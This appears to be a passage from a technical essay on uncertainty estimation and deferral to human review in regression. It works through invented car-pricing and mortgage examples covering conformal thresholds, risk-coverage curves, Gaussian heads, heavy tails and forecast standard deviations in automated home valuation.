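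Li and colleagues give a version that holds for any sample size. With m additional cases and a budget γ, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (1 − γ)(m + 1) rounded up. With 99 cars and a budget of 30%, it is the 70th smallest score. A new car's chance of deferral is then at most 30%, averaged over the draw of those 99 cars. The model must not have trained on these cars, because it usually makes smaller errors on its training cases. A threshold based on training cases would probably be too low, and the dealer would defer more cars than planned.

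These guarantees cover how many cases the system defers, not whether it defers the right ones, so a score drawn at random would meet the budget just as well.

### When the variance estimate is noisy

The dealer doesn't know the true variance and has to estimate it. Denis and colleagues derive a formula for how much loss this adds compared with the ideal rule. The first part is the squared gap between the model's estimate and the conditional mean, which applies to automated cases. The second is the gap between the true variance and the threshold, |σ²(x) − c|, which applies to each case wrongly automated or deferred. With a threshold of 4 million, automating a car whose true variance is 4.2 million adds only 0.2 million to the loss, compared with 12 million for the convertible.

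Wrongly automating a car is therefore the more dangerous mistake, because its cost has no upper limit, while an unnecessary review can waste at most c, here 4 million. The model is most likely to underestimate the variance where it has few similar cases to learn from.

Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, respond to this with a statistical test. It starts from the assumption that the variance is at least c, and automates a case only if the data give enough evidence against that. In the simplest version, which gives equal weight to k similar cars and assumes Gaussian prices, the dealer automates a car if the estimated variance is at most

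c(1 − z√(2/k)),

where z comes from the normal distribution and depends on how strict the test is. At the usual 5% level, z is 1.645. Suppose c is 4 million and the estimated variance is 3 million. A plain threshold would automate the car. The test automates it if the estimate comes from 200 similar cars, because the limit is then 3.34 million, but defers it if the estimate comes from 20, because the limit is only 1.92 million. With five or fewer similar cars the limit is negative, so the dealer defers the car whatever the estimate is. Setting the level to 50% makes z zero and gives back the plain threshold.

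In simulations where Noskov and colleagues knew the true variances, a stricter test reduced the cost for cases the dealer should defer and raised it for cases the dealer should automate. They also tried the stricter test on the aerofoil data, split so that many test cases came from a region with little training data. It gave a lower squared error than the plain threshold at the same automation rate, but it couldn't reach high automation rates because it defers every case with too little data nearby.

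Whether the dealer should be this cautious depends on its aims. A Bayesian calculation also allows for noise, by averaging over the variances that are plausible given the data. For 20 similar cars with an estimated variance of 3 million, the standard formula for Gaussian prices with no prior information gives an expected squared error of about 3.5 million. This is still below 4 million, so a dealer who only wants the lowest average cost should accept the automated estimate for the car that the test defers. The test suits a dealer for whom one bad purchase is worse than several unnecessary inspections, as Noskov and colleagues assume.

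### Training on all cases or only the automated ones

Li and colleagues show how training a model only on the cases it will handle can go wrong when those cases are chosen at the same time as the estimates are fitted. The approach is tempting because the model's errors on convertibles don't matter if experts will price the convertibles anyway.

Suppose that early in training the model overprices the electric hatchbacks by 3,000 euros. Their expected squared error is 10 million, above the threshold of 4 million, so the system defers them. Deferred cars no longer influence training, and the model never learns their prices. Only 1 million of the error is conditional variance. The rest is bias, and a model trained on every car could remove it and then handle these cars without review. Li and colleagues prove that joint training can get stuck this way even when the model is flexible enough to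 represent the right answer.

They also prove that training on all cases is optimal whenever the model can represent the true conditional mean, because the best estimate for each car does not then depend on which other cars the dealer defers. This argument fails when the model is too simple. A straight line through curved data, for example, can fit one part well only by fitting another part badly. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier example of classification by straight lines. One line classifies 24 of 35 points correctly and needs 20 deferrals to reach 34 correct answers, if the human is always right. Another classifies only 21 correctly but needs 15 deferrals to reach the same total, so it works better with human review. A more flexible classifier removes this trade-off.

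Cheng and colleagues proposed a joint training method and presented theorems stating that it recovers the best estimates and deferrals. Li and colleagues reply that two of these theorems are incorrect as stated because they omit the condition that the model must be able to represent the best solution.

The experiments are less clear-cut than the theory. Li and colleagues compared SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns to estimate and defer together, with an ordinary network trained on all cases and a separate model that predicts that network's loss. The table gives the average squared error on the automated cases with a deferral budget of 30%.

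| Dataset | SelectiveNet, trained on automated cases | SelectiveNet, trained on a mixture | Ordinary network, trained on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 66.0 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| Aerofoils | 4.98 | 4.85 | 6.55 |
| Parkinson's disease | 11.7 | 12.1 | 6.94 |
| Energy | 1.54 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

Training on all cases clearly did better on two datasets and worse on the aerofoils, and the differences on the energy data are within the noise. The methods also choose deferrals differently, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. Still, an ordinary model with a separate deferral rule is much simpler to build and maintain, and these results give little reason to start with anything more complicated.

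In another experiment with a fixed review cost of 2, Li and colleagues included the simplest baseline, deferring every case. The only method that beat it on every dataset combined a network trained on all cases with a deferral rule that estimates the loss from similar cases.

### Risk-coverage curves

The usual way to test an uncertainty score is to sort the test cases from least to most uncertain and see how the average error grows as the model handles more of them. Here are ten invented cars, sorted by predicted standard deviation:

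| Automation rate | Predicted standard deviation of the car added | Its absolute error | Average error on automated cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| 20% | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| 30% | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| 40% | 900 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 50% | 1,100 | 600 | 600 |
| 60% | 1,300 | 1,000 | 667 |
| 70% | 1,600 | 800 | 686 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 2,400 | 900 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 |

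Plotting the last column against the first gives the risk-coverage curve. If the dealer defers three of the ten cars, the average error falls from 1,200 euros to 686. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) defines the area under this curve (AURC) as the average of the last column, which is 675 euros here. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected error at a randomly chosen automation rate.

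A low AURC can come from accurate estimates or from a good ranking. A second model might have exactly half the error on each car but give every car the same standard deviation. The dealer could then only choose deferrals at random, so the expected error would be 600 euros at every automation rate, and the AURC would also be 600 euros. This is lower than the first model's 675 euros, even though the second model's standard deviations provide no ranking.

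Geifman and colleagues separate the two by comparing the AURC with that of an ideal ranking, which sorts the cases in hindsight by their actual errors. The difference is the excess AURC.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error with no deferral | 1,200 | 600 |
| AURC | 675 | 600 |
| AURC with the ideal ranking | 633 | 317 |
| Excess AURC | 42 | 283 |

The first model ranks far better as measured by excess AURC, but the better choice depends on the automation rate, because the two curves cross at 50%. If a dealer automates 30% of the cars, the average error is 400 euros with the first model and 600 with the second. At 70%, it is 686 euros with the first and 600 with the second. Someone who knows the planned automation rate should compare the curves at that rate instead of averaging over rates that will never be used.

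If a model is poor, the first thing to try is a better one, because that can improve accuracy more than deferral does. In Dombry and Zaoui's results on the aerofoil data, a random forest that predicts distributions had an average CRPS of 1.53 with no deferral and 1.11 with half the cases deferred. For a nearest-neighbour model, the CRPS fell from 3.41 to 2.73. Even with 90% of the cases deferred, it was 2.10, worse than the forest's with no deferral. The same was true on the concrete data.

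For regression, the ideal ranking is also a stricter standard than it looks, because even a model with the exact conditional distributions can't predict which of two identical hatchbacks will sell for an unusual price. On a large lot with equal numbers of hatchbacks and convertibles, random deferral gives an AURC of 1,995 euros, ranking by the true standard deviations gives 1,165, and the ideal ranking, made in hindsight, gives about 660. Any model using the same inputs would therefore have an excess of at least about 500 euros on that lot. An excess of 42, as in the ten-car example, would be suspiciously low in practice.

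The AURC also gives a lot of weight to the cases the model is most sure about, because they enter every average. With ten cars, an extra 1,000 euros of error on the first car adds 293 euros to the AURC, while the same error on the last car adds 10. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) considers this effect excessive and proposes an alternative for classifiers, which counts undetected failures as a share of all cases, including the deferred ones. If the dealer applied the same idea to prices, the error would add 100 euros on the first car and 10 on the last.

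Papers also differ in how they calculate AURC. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the range from 1/n to 1, where n is the number of cases. For the ten cars, this gives 667 euros instead of 675. The difference is small here, but AURC values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same formula, loss and test cases.

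### Calibration as a test for deferral

A developer who chooses the model whose probabilities agree best with observed frequencies may get one that can't identify which cases to defer. For example, a model that gives every car the marginal distribution matches those frequencies on average, but its risk-coverage curve is flat because it assigns every car the same uncertainty.

A badly calibrated model can also rank the cars correctly by uncertainty. If a model's correct standard deviations are all tripled, far more than 90% of prices fall inside its 90% intervals, but the order of the cars doesn't change, so a dealer with a fixed budget would defer the same ones. But a dealer who sets the threshold from the price of a review would pay for inspections that aren't worth the money. The hatchback's stated variance, for example, would rise from 1 million to 9 million, above the threshold of 4 million.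 Calibration therefore matters more when a price sets the threshold than when a budget does.

Even a variance that is correct on average isn't enough to decide which cars to defer. The marginal model assigns every car a variance of 8.5 million, which matches its average squared error on the lot. The next table compares it with a model that assigns each car its correct variance, for two prices of review. Costs are in millions of squared euros per car.

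| Price of review | Marginal model | Cost | Correct variances | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Defers every car | 4.0 | Defers the convertibles | 2.5 |
| 10 | Automates every car | 8.5 | Defers the convertibles | 5.5 |

With the marginal model, the dealer makes the best decision available to someone who can't tell the cars apart. The extra cost of 1.5 or 3 million per car comes entirely from the model's lack of sharpness.

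## When Gaussian uncertainty is good enough

A Gaussian head is a pair of outputs at the end of a neural network, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for each case. The design goes back to a 1994 paper by Nix and Weigend. Because a variance has to be positive, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, pass the raw output a through the function ln(1 + eᵃ) and add a tiny constant. Training then minimizes the average log score, which for a case with true value y is

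½ ln σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)),

plus a constant that doesn't affect training. If the variance were the same for every case, this would amount to minimizing the squared error.

Real prices are rarely exactly bell-shaped. Even so, a Gaussian head can learn everything that deferral under squared error requires.

### The right mean and variance from the wrong shape

Suppose that cars with inputs x have a true mean price m and a true variance v, and that their price distribution can have any shape. If the head predicts a mean μ and a variance s, the expected squared error is v + (m − μ)², so the expected log score is

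½ ln s + (v + (m − μ)²) / (2s).

For any s, this is smallest when μ equals m. That leaves ½ ln s + v/(2s), whose slope in s is (s − v)/(2s²). The slope is negative when s is below v and positive when it is above, so the minimum is at s = v. The best-fitting Gaussian therefore has the true conditional mean and variance. This holds even if the true distribution is skewed or has several peaks, because the formula depends on that distribution only through m and v. *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2021) derives the same result for several targets at once.

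The result holds only if there is enough training data, the network is flexible enough to give each kind of car its own mean and variance, and the true variance is finite. The last condition fails only for distributions with extremely heavy tails.

For the five convertibles that sold for between 17,000 and 28,000 euros, the best-fitting Gaussian has the wrong shape but the right mean and standard deviation, which are all that deferral under squared error uses. With a threshold of 4 million squared euros, the dealer defers these convertibles. It would make the same estimates and the same decision if it knew their true distribution.

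Cervera and colleagues tested a more extreme case, generating outcomes that fell about 50 above or about 50 below a curve with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 3 around each value. A Gaussian head trained on 1,000 examples learned roughly the right mean and variance, even though almost no outcomes lie near the mean. The mean and variance are enough for deferral under squared error, but steering a car by the mean would be dangerous at a fork in the road, where the average of "left" and "right" leads between the lanes.

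They also trained networks to predict steering angles from real camera images. The log score was −2.00 with the same variance for every image, −2.76 with a Gaussian head, and −2.91 with a normalizing flow, which can represent a distribution of almost any shape. Most of the improvement came from letting the spread vary between images. The flow improved the score by a further 0.15, which is not much larger than the standard errors of the last two scores (0.09 and 0.10).

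### Scores that rank cases identically

Every Gaussian distribution is the same curve, stretched by σ and shifted to μ. Any measure of its width in euros is therefore σ times a constant, such as 3.29σ for the central 90% interval and σ/√π for the CRPS entropy. The entropy under the log score and the chance that the estimate is off by more than 2,000 euros also rise with σ, so all of these scores put the cars in the same order. Fishkov and colleagues found on real datasets that the rankings from all their scoring rules agreed perfectly when they summarized each prediction as a single Gaussian.

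Scores that depend on both the mean and the standard deviation can rank cases differently from the standard deviation alone. A car with an estimate of 25,000 euros and a standard deviation of 4,000 has a 4% chance of selling for less than 18,000. For a car with an estimate of 18,500 and a standard deviation of 1,000, the chance is 31%.

The argument holds for any distribution shape, Gaussian or not, as long as every case has the same one. Suppose every car's price distribution had the skewed shape of the five convertible sales, but with different centres and widths. The standard deviation would still rank the cars correctly, whether the score was squared error, absolute error or the CRPS, but the values in euros would be off. The CRPS entropy of the five sales is 1,840 euros, while a Gaussian with the same variance gives 2,285, so a dealer with a fixed price per review would defer slightly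 too many cars.

### What a histogram of prices shows

Suppose a car lot has equal numbers of small cars, which sell for 10,000 euros on average, and large cars, which sell for 30,000. Within each group, prices are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2,000 euros. A histogram of all the prices has two peaks and almost nothing near the overall mean of 20,000. A Gaussian fitted to all the prices would peak in that gap and have a standard deviation of about 10,200 euros.

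A Gaussian head that receives the car's size as an input does not have this problem, because it can give each car a bell curve with the correct centre and width. The histogram shows the marginal distribution, but the head models the conditional distribution, which is Gaussian for every car on this lot.

Madhusudhanan and colleagues overlook this distinction when they argue for a more flexible model. They plot the distribution of the target for four public datasets, find several peaks in two of them, and conclude that a Gaussian would be inaccurate. They may well be right, but the plots can't establish this, because differences between cases could produce the same peaks even if the uncertainty about each case were Gaussian.

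The model's errors are a better guide, but only after each is divided by the standard deviation the model predicted for that car. On the earlier lot of hatchbacks and convertibles, about 1.4% of the raw errors exceed three times the overall standard deviation of 2,915 euros, compared with 0.3% for a single Gaussian. The tails look too heavy only because the lot mixes cars with narrow and wide distributions. After division by 1,000 euros for the hatchbacks and 4,000 for the convertibles, the errors follow a standard normal distribution exactly.

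If the scaled errors still aren't Gaussian, the cause could be the shape of the error distribution or badly estimated standard deviations. The combined errors may also look symmetrical even if some types of car have a long upper tail and others a long lower one, so the check is worth repeating for each type.

### How training can neglect hard cases

The best-fitting Gaussian has the right mean, but training doesn't always find it. Training changes each estimate according to the slope of the log score with respect to μ, which is (μ − y)/σ². Under squared error, the slope is proportional to μ − y. Under the log score, an error of 1,000 euros on a convertible therefore has a sixteenth of the influence of the same error on a hatchback, because the convertible's variance is 16 times as large.

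Giving less weight to errors where the predicted variance is high is sensible if the variance reflects real scatter, because a noisy price is weaker evidence about the mean. It is a problem if the variance is high because the estimate is bad. If the network overprices the electric hatchbacks by 3,000 euros early in training, the variance output rises to match their average squared error of 10 million. A 3,000-euro error on an electric car then has a slope of 0.0003, while a typical 1,000-euro error on a petrol car with a variance of 1 million has a slope of 0.001, so the smaller error has more than three times the influence. Training should eventually correct the electric car estimates, because their errors are all in the same direction while those on petrol cars mostly cancel out, but it may take a very long time.

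Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed how slow training on the Gaussian log score can be, even for a simple sine curve with very little noise. A network trained on squared error fitted the curve in 100,000 updates, but the same network trained on the Gaussian log score still hadn't fitted all of it after 10 million. It first learned roughly a straight line, with a variance large enough to account for its errors. It then began to fit the curve from one end, and the variance there shrank, which gave those points even more influence. The weight on the badly fitted points fell to about a hundredth of what equal weighting would give them.

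To fix this, they multiplied each case's log score by σ^(2β) and treated this factor as a constant when computing the slopes. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary log score, and setting it to 1 trains the mean as squared error would. They recommend 0.5, which would give the convertible a quarter of the hatchback's influence instead of a sixteenth. The table shows root mean squared errors for an energy dataset and for predicting the movement of a sliding object. The last column gives the number of datasets, out of 12, on which a method was the most accurate or statistically tied for most accurate.

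| Training loss | Energy | Sliding object | Best or tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian log score | 2.25 | 0.0192 | 5 |
| Weighted log score, β = 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.0064 | 7 |
| Squared error | 0.92 | 0.0068 | 12 |

In the sliding-object data, the cases that the ordinary log score neglected were the most important ones, because they captured the non-trivial physical interactions.

A model with this problem defers too much. If the mean is stuck at a wrong value, the variance that minimizes the log score is v + (m − μ)², the expected squared error of the model's estimate. Sending the overpriced electric hatchbacks to review is then the right decision, but better training would have made the review unnecessary.

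*Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a useful test: a model with a variance output should have a squared error no worse than that of a comparable model that predicts only the mean. Its method trains the mean output exactly as a squared-error loss would and prevents the variance output from influencing the layers the two outputs share.

### Is the training problem still serious?

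*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) mostly failed to reproduce earlier findings that training with the Gaussian log score makes the mean less accurate. Jordahn and colleagues compared training methods on data about molecules, faces, houses and songs, and used the accuracy of the mean to decide when to stop training. For ages estimated from photographs, the average error was 4.88 years with a constant variance and 4.86 with the ordinary Gaussian log score. For California house prices, the log score had the lower error, 0.291 against 0.308. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers stopped training when the log score on held-out data was best, before the mean had converged.

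Other recent results are mixed. *Halo* (2026) reports that also predicting the spread improved point forecasts of time series. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found that the Gaussian log score did better than squared error on a particle physics problem. It also reported that writing the Gaussian in terms of different parameters, another proposed remedy, can reduce accuracy when the data contain no noise. But *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) reports that large predicted variances still make it harder to learn the mean when some target values are rare in the training data.

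Training can fail badly, as it did on the sine curve, but the newer comparisons suggest that it usually doesn't if it runs for long enough. A developer can check for this failure by training the same network on squared error and comparing its predictions with the Gaussian model's means.

Poor training can also be mistaken for the wrong distribution shape. On the public Naval dataset, Madhusudhanan and colleagues report a log score of 0.74 for their network with a Gaussian head and −5.30 with a flexible distribution, and they attribute the gap to shape. But they also report −5.63 for an ensemble of Gaussian networks on the same data, so the Gaussian shape can't explain the gap. A problem with training or data scaling is more likely.

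### Variances that shrink towards zero

Jordahn and colleagues did find a different problem. A large network can reproduce every car price in its training data, including the random part. Its errors on those cars then approach zero, and so does the variance that minimizes the log score. Its errors on new cars don't shrink, but its predicted variance for them is also close to zero.

*Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) describes an opposite extreme. Developers often add a penalty for complexity to stop a network from memorizing its training data. Even a slight penalty on the mean can make the network predict nearly the same value for every case and treat all the remaining variation as noise. Wong-Toi and colleagues found that models can switch abruptly between the two extremes as the penalties on the mean and variance change in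 strength. A good fit requires balancing the two penalties, and their analysis reduces the search for that balance from two settings to one.

Jordahn and colleagues offer a simpler remedy. They found that the shrunken variances often still ranked the cases correctly, and that multiplying them by one constant, estimated on held-out data, restored the scale. The scale matters to a dealer who sends a car to human review when its predicted variance exceeds 4 million squared euros. If the predicted standard deviations were ten times too small, that dealer would send no cars to review, because even the convertible's predicted variance would be only 160,000 squared euros.

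They also tried keeping the trained mean fixed and then fitting the variance to held-out cases, using the network's intermediate layers. This can't harm the point estimates, and on most datasets it gave log scores at least as good as learning both together. On one chemistry task, it needed only 200 held-out molecules to beat the other methods. But on California house prices, Seitzer and colleagues' weighted log score did better, at 0.434 against 0.519.

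After variance estimates were added to two large chemistry models, removing the molecules with the highest predicted uncertainty reduced the average error almost as fast as removing those with the largest actual errors. The predicted distributions were still Gaussian or mixtures of Gaussians with the same mean, so the ranking didn't depend on modelling skew or separate peaks.

### Averaging several Gaussian models

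Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend training several networks, five by default, from different random starting points. Each network predicts a Gaussian for each case, and the average of these Gaussians is a mixture that can have several peaks. To make quantiles easier to compute, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. This variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means, so it includes the networks' disagreement. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, also use this single Gaussian for prediction intervals and suggest its variance as a score for deferral.

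Suppose one network prices a car at 17,000 euros and another at 23,000, both with a standard deviation of 1,000. An equal mixture of the two has a mean of 20,000 euros and a variance of 1 million + 9 million, or 10 million. The mixture assigns a 2.3% probability to a price between 19,000 and 21,000 euros, while a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance assigns 25%. If the mixture is correct, replacing it with the Gaussian worsens the expected log score by about 0.46. The replacement changes nothing under squared error, which depends only on the mean and variance. The CRPS entropy barely changes here, from 1,782 to 1,784 euros, though the difference can be larger for other mixtures.

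In *Inverse modelling of a laser-plasma accelerator* (2026), an ensemble whose members predict mixtures has a much better log score than one that predicts a single peak (−1.91 against −0.81, where lower is better), even though the two are almost equally accurate. They explain 91.0% and 91.3% of the variance, respectively, and the 95% intervals of both contain 95% of the true values. The benefit varies by dataset. In *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles* (2023), mixtures improved the log score on a yacht dataset from 1.18 to 0.49 in their best setting, but made no difference on power plant data, where both methods scored 2.79.

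Fishkov and colleagues' results favour using a single Gaussian for deferral. They measured how well each uncertainty score identifies inaccurate predictions, using a ratio for which lower is better. With CRPS entropy as the score, the full mixture and the single Gaussian both got 0.327. Averaging the individual networks' CRPS entropies, which ignores disagreement between their means, gave a clearly worse 0.356. However, all the networks had Gaussian heads, so the comparison is weak evidence about data in which the shape of the distribution differs strongly from case to case.

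## Where Gaussian uncertainty leads to the wrong decision

A Gaussian head can learn the correct mean and variance whatever the shape of the price distribution, and a dealer who measures loss by squared error needs only those two values. Other decisions depend on other properties of the distribution, such as the chance of a ruinous loss or the chance that a house is worth less than its loan. In the car and house examples below, the Gaussian has the correct mean and variance, so the wrong decisions come from its shape.

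### Rare large losses

Student's t distribution is symmetric like a Gaussian but has heavier tails, meaning it gives more probability to values far from the centre. The tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom decreases. Suppose hatchback prices follow a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same mean (20,000 euros) and standard deviation (1,000 euros) as the model's Gaussian.

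| Sale price | Gaussian | t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1,000 euros of the estimate | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Within 2,000 euros of the estimate | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| More than 3,000 euros below it | 1 in 741 | 1 in 144 |
| More than 5,000 euros below it | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 617 |

A shortfall of more than 3,000 euros is about five times as likely as the Gaussian implies, and one of more than 5,000 euros is over 5,000 times as likely. A developer will not discover this by checking whether about 95% of prices fall within two standard deviations.

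Suppose a small dealer pays 20,000 euros for each hatchback and can't afford many losses above 3,000 euros. It lets the software buy a car without human review only if the chance of such a loss is below 1 in 200. Under the Gaussian, every hatchback meets this rule, so the software buys them all. The true chance is 1 in 144, so an expert should have reviewed every one. Over 10,000 purchases, the dealer would have about 69 losses of this size instead of the 13 predicted by the Gaussian.

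Heavy tails also cause some trouble under squared error, because a few extreme sales can dominate an estimate of the variance. With 3 degrees of freedom the variance is finite, but estimates from small groups of similar cars vary widely. With 2 or fewer the variance is infinite, and the estimate never converges, however many sales the developer collects.

### A car with two possible prices

Suppose a car is worth 20,000 euros, or 8,000 if it has hidden damage, and the chance of damage is 20%. The mean is 17,600 euros and the standard deviation is 4,800. A Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation peaks at 17,600 euros and puts 16.5% of its probability within 1,000 euros of that value, although the car is never worth an amount in that range.

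The dealer can buy this car for 12,000 euros, and an inspection for damage costs 500. Without an inspection, the dealer has a 20% chance of losing 4,000 euros. That probability already takes the low asking price into account. The average loss is 800 euros, so the inspection is worth paying for. The Gaussian gives only a 12% chance of a price below 12,000 euros, with an average loss of about 2,400 when that happens. By that estimate, the inspection is worth about 290 euros, so the software would skip it and buy the car.

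From the two peaks, a reviewer can also see that someone needs to check the car for damage, and that this check will remove the uncertainty. The reviewer couldn't learn this from the standard deviation of 4,800 euros alone. A rare car whose price is uncertain for many small reasons could have the same standard deviation, but it would need a full valuation by a specialist.

### Losses on one side only

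A lender that takes a house as security loses money if the borrower defaults and the house sells for less than the loan. It gains nothing if the house is worth more than expected. Two houses each secure a loan of 160,000 euros. One may have a valuable extension that isn't in the records, and the other may have subsidence.

| | Possible extension | Possible subsidence |
|---|---|---|
| Value with 80% probability | 180,000 | 220,000 |
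| Value with 20% probability | 280,000 | 120,000 |
| Mean | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Standard deviation | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Chance of a value below the loan, Gaussian | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Chance of a value below the loan, true | 0% | 20% |

If the lender can pay for only one appraisal, it should choose the house with possible subsidence. The Gaussian assigns both houses the same risk, so it gives the lender no basis for choosing between them. Any other score that depends only on the mean and variance has the same problem.

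A Gaussian also has no lower bound, which matters for cheap items with uncertain prices. Suppose a lender takes an old car as security for a loan of 1,000 euros. Cars like it sell for 3,000 euros on average, with a standard deviation of 2,500 euros, and their prices follow a lognormal distribution, so the logarithm of the price is Gaussian. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation gives an 11.5% chance that the car sells for a negative price. It also puts the lender's average shortfall after a default at about 300 euros, when the true figure is 34 euros.

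If half of such borrowers default, the Gaussian implies that an inspection before lending can save at most 150 euros on average, but the true maximum is 17 euros. A lender who trusts the Gaussian will therefore pay 100 euros for an inspection that isn't worth it. Counting negative prices as zero would lower the 150 euros to 80, and the lender would then skip the inspection.

### Forecast standard deviation in mortgage lending

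Mortgage lenders have made decisions like these for over twenty years using automated valuation models, programs that estimate what a home is worth. Many of these models report a forecast standard deviation (FSD), the expected spread of the percentage error for that home. Lenders usually interpret the FSD by assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, about 68% of homes with an FSD of 10% should sell within 10% of the estimate, and about 95% within 20%.

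Cagan (2006), in *Method and apparatus for constructing a forecast standard deviation*, a patent application by the data company First American, describes where the measure came from. Vendors already supplied confidence scores, but one might give a letter and another a percentage, so several large users asked for a standard deviation that they could compare across models. Cagan's method needs no knowledge of how the model works:

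1. Take all the homes sold in a recent period of, say, three or six months, and have the model value each one without seeing its sale price.
2. Divide the homes into groups, first by the model's own confidence score and then by state, county, type of property and price level. There may be thousands of groups.
3. In each group, square the percentage errors, average them and take the square root. Every new home in the group gets this number as its FSD.
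4. Check each state and county by dividing every error by its FSD. If the typical result is 1.05 instead of 1, multiply all the FSDs there by 1.05.

This gives a spread that depends on the inputs, which is a big improvement on one error figure for the whole country. But Cagan allows developers to remove or correct homes with extremely high or low valuations before the calculation. That makes sense when a sale price is missing a zero. Removing a home whose valuation was simply very wrong hides the kind of error a lender should worry about.

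The calculation also measures errors from zero instead of from their average, so it mixes bias with spread. In Cagan's example, nine valuations are all too high, by 6% to 10%. Their ordinary standard deviation is 1.4%, but their FSD is 8.6%. A lender who applies the normal curve would think about half of these homes were undervalued, when none were.

Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from American lenders, reported confidence in its own model as "high" for an FSD of up to 13%, "medium" for 13% to 20% and "low" above that. In *Metrics Matter*, Gordon (2005), who ran the company's collateral modelling, recommended the FSD as the best measure of expected accuracy. He also told lenders to test it on sales too recent to appear in public records, by counting how many prices fall within 1, 1.28 and 1.65 FSDs of the estimate. At least 68% should fall within 1 FSD, about 80% within 1.28 and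 about 90% within 1.65.

This is good advice, and it would catch a vendor whose FSDs are much too small, but it wouldn't detect heavy tails. If the errors followed the t distribution from the hatchback example, 82%, 89% and 93% of prices would fall inside the three ranges, so the model would look better than promised. The data on Cagan's nine overvalued homes would also come very close to passing, since six of the nine (67%) are within one FSD.

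Gordon adds that a lender can use the FSD to calculate the probability of a loss on the collateral. Suppose the FSD is 10% and the lender offers 80% of the estimated value. The home is worth less than the loan if its value is more than two FSDs below the estimate, which has a probability of 2.3% under a Gaussian and 2.0% under the t distribution, so the Gaussian works well enough. For a loan of 70%, the threshold is three FSDs, and the probability is 0.13% under the Gaussian and 0.69% under the t distribution. A lender who uses the Gaussian to decide when to skip the appraisal would therefore underestimate the risk most on the loans that seem safest.

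HouseCanary, a current vendor, still interprets the forecast standard deviation (FSD) as if errors were normally distributed. Its help page *When generating an automated valuation for a property* describes a range of one FSD as containing the sale price about 68% of the time. HouseCanary's confidence score expresses the FSD in a different format.

### How valuation errors are really distributed

Pace and Calabrese (2021), in *Ignoring Spatial and Spatiotemporal Dependence in the Disturbances*, used the accuracy figures Zillow published in September 2016. The national median error was 4.5%, and 89.7% of estimates were within 20% of the sale price. If the errors were Gaussian with that median, only about 0.3% of estimates would be off by more than 20%. The actual share was 10.3%, more than 30 times as many.

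Pace and Calabrese then found the t distribution that matches both figures. It has 1.37 degrees of freedom, so its variance is infinite. For individual cities, the degrees of freedom ranged from 1.06 in Philadelphia to 2.19 in Denver, and only Denver, Portland and Seattle had a finite variance. The fitted distribution puts 5.2% of estimates more than 50% off in Pittsburgh, compared with 1.1% in Seattle. Off-market homes in 2019 gave a similar range, from 1.37 to 2.22. If the variance is infinite, an interval built from a standard deviation is meaningless. Pace and Calabrese suggest using the quantiles of a heavy-tailed distribution instead.

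The infinite variance is the weakest part of this result. The t distribution's two parameters were fitted to only two published percentages, so the fit can't test whether the t distribution is the right shape. Its behavior far beyond 20% is extrapolation.

A more basic problem with judging FSDs by these figures is that they pool all homes, and mixing easy and hard cases can produce heavy tails by itself, as it did on the lot of hatchbacks and convertibles. Suppose errors are Gaussian for every home, with a standard deviation of 5.4% for 80% of homes and 31% for the other 20%. The median error is then 4.5%, and 10.3% of estimates miss by more than 20%, as Zillow reported.

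The Zillow figures are therefore strong evidence against using one Gaussian for all homes, but much weaker evidence against using a separate Gaussian for each home. Dividing each home's error by its own FSD would settle whether separate Gaussians fit, and vendors could easily publish the results because Cagan's procedure already includes this calculation.

Pace and Calabrese also give a reason to expect heavier tails as models improve. The price of a home depends partly on influences that it shares with its neighbours. If a model ignores location, its error for each home combines many separate influences, and sums of independent influences tend to look Gaussian. They measure tail weight with the kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for heavy tails. The average of k independent errors, each with kurtosis κ, has a kurtosis of

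3 + (κ − 3)/k.

If κ is 9, averaging six errors reduces it to 4. A better model accounts for the shared influences and leaves only what is specific to each home, so its errors are smaller but less Gaussian. In American census data from 2000, Pace and Calabrese found an almost perfectly linear relation between a model's fit and the heaviness of its error tails. A vendor who has shown that a Gaussian was adequate may therefore need to check again after improving the model.

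### A probability instead of a standard deviation

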